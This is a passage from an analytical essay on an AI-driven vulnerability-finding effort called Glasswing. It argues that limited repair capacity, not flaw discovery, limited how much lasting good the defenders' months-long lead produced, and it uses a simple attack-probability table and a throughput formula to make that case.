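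The case against a few months changing the outcome is that defenders left most of their lead unused. Between late May and early November, maintainers repaired about 100 of the reported flaws a month. At that rate, the 4,458 still waiting on 2 November would take almost four years to repair. Many will turn out to be minor or not real, but repairing even a quarter of them would take most of a year. Attackers can now use their own models to look for the same flaws.

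An average over all flaws also doesn't show how fixing them protects a program, since an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding and using each one that remains. The attacker's chance of getting in is 1 − 0.9^*n*, where *n* is the number of flaws left.

| Flaws repaired | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
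| 0 | 20 | 88% |
| 2 | 18 | 85% |
| 10 | 10 | 65% |
| 18 | 2 | 19% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% |

The first two repairs lower the risk by 3 percentage points and the last two by 19. If maintainers repair 12% of the flaws in every program, hardly any program becomes much safer. The same number of repairs would do far more good if they removed nearly all the flaws in a few programs that everyone depends on. Real flaws aren't equally easy to find, and new code brings new ones, so no program stays free of flaws for long. But the example shows why the number of flaws found, which Anthropic publicised most, is a poor guide to how well it used the lead.

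The lead probably did some lasting good, mostly in large companies' software, where outsiders can't count it. The evidence doesn't show that it changed the overall outcome. Attacks rose around the time the lead was due to end, and they mostly used weaknesses that the project was never going to repair.

### Turning a lead into something that lasts

A lead matters in the long run only to the extent that people use it to produce lasting results before it ends. If the lead lasts *L* months, preparation takes the first *d* months, and people then complete *r* lasting results a month, they end up with *r* × (*L* − *d*). A better tool for finding flaws doesn't increase that total if finding them is no longer the bottleneck.

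For Glasswing's open-source work, *r* was about 100 repairs a month, so one more month of lead would have added roughly 100 repairs. Doubling the number of people who could check findings and write repairs might have added about 600 over the whole period, if checking and repair had grown together. General models were about to take over finding flaws, but they couldn't supply reviewers. Someone who wanted to help in 2025 could therefore have done more by recruiting reviewers and paying maintainers than by building another system for finding flaws.

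Some of this preparation could have happened before anyone knew when a model like Mythos Preview would arrive. Maintainers could have agreed on what evidence a report must contain, and companies could have practised installing urgent updates faster. These steps would have reduced *d* and raised *r*, and they would have helped with ordinary flaws even if the model had come years later.

The calculation of how often a few months would reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive counts a protective tool as a success if it arrives first. Glasswing's tool arrived first by months, but most of the flaws it found were still open when the lead ran out. For a DNA-screening tool, the equivalent of a repair is a company that checks every order with it. For a negotiation aid, it is a signed agreement that both sides keep. A funder who expects a three-month lead should ask how many repairs, or their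 equivalents, people could complete in that time. If the answer is none, the funder should work on making them faster before paying for a better tool.
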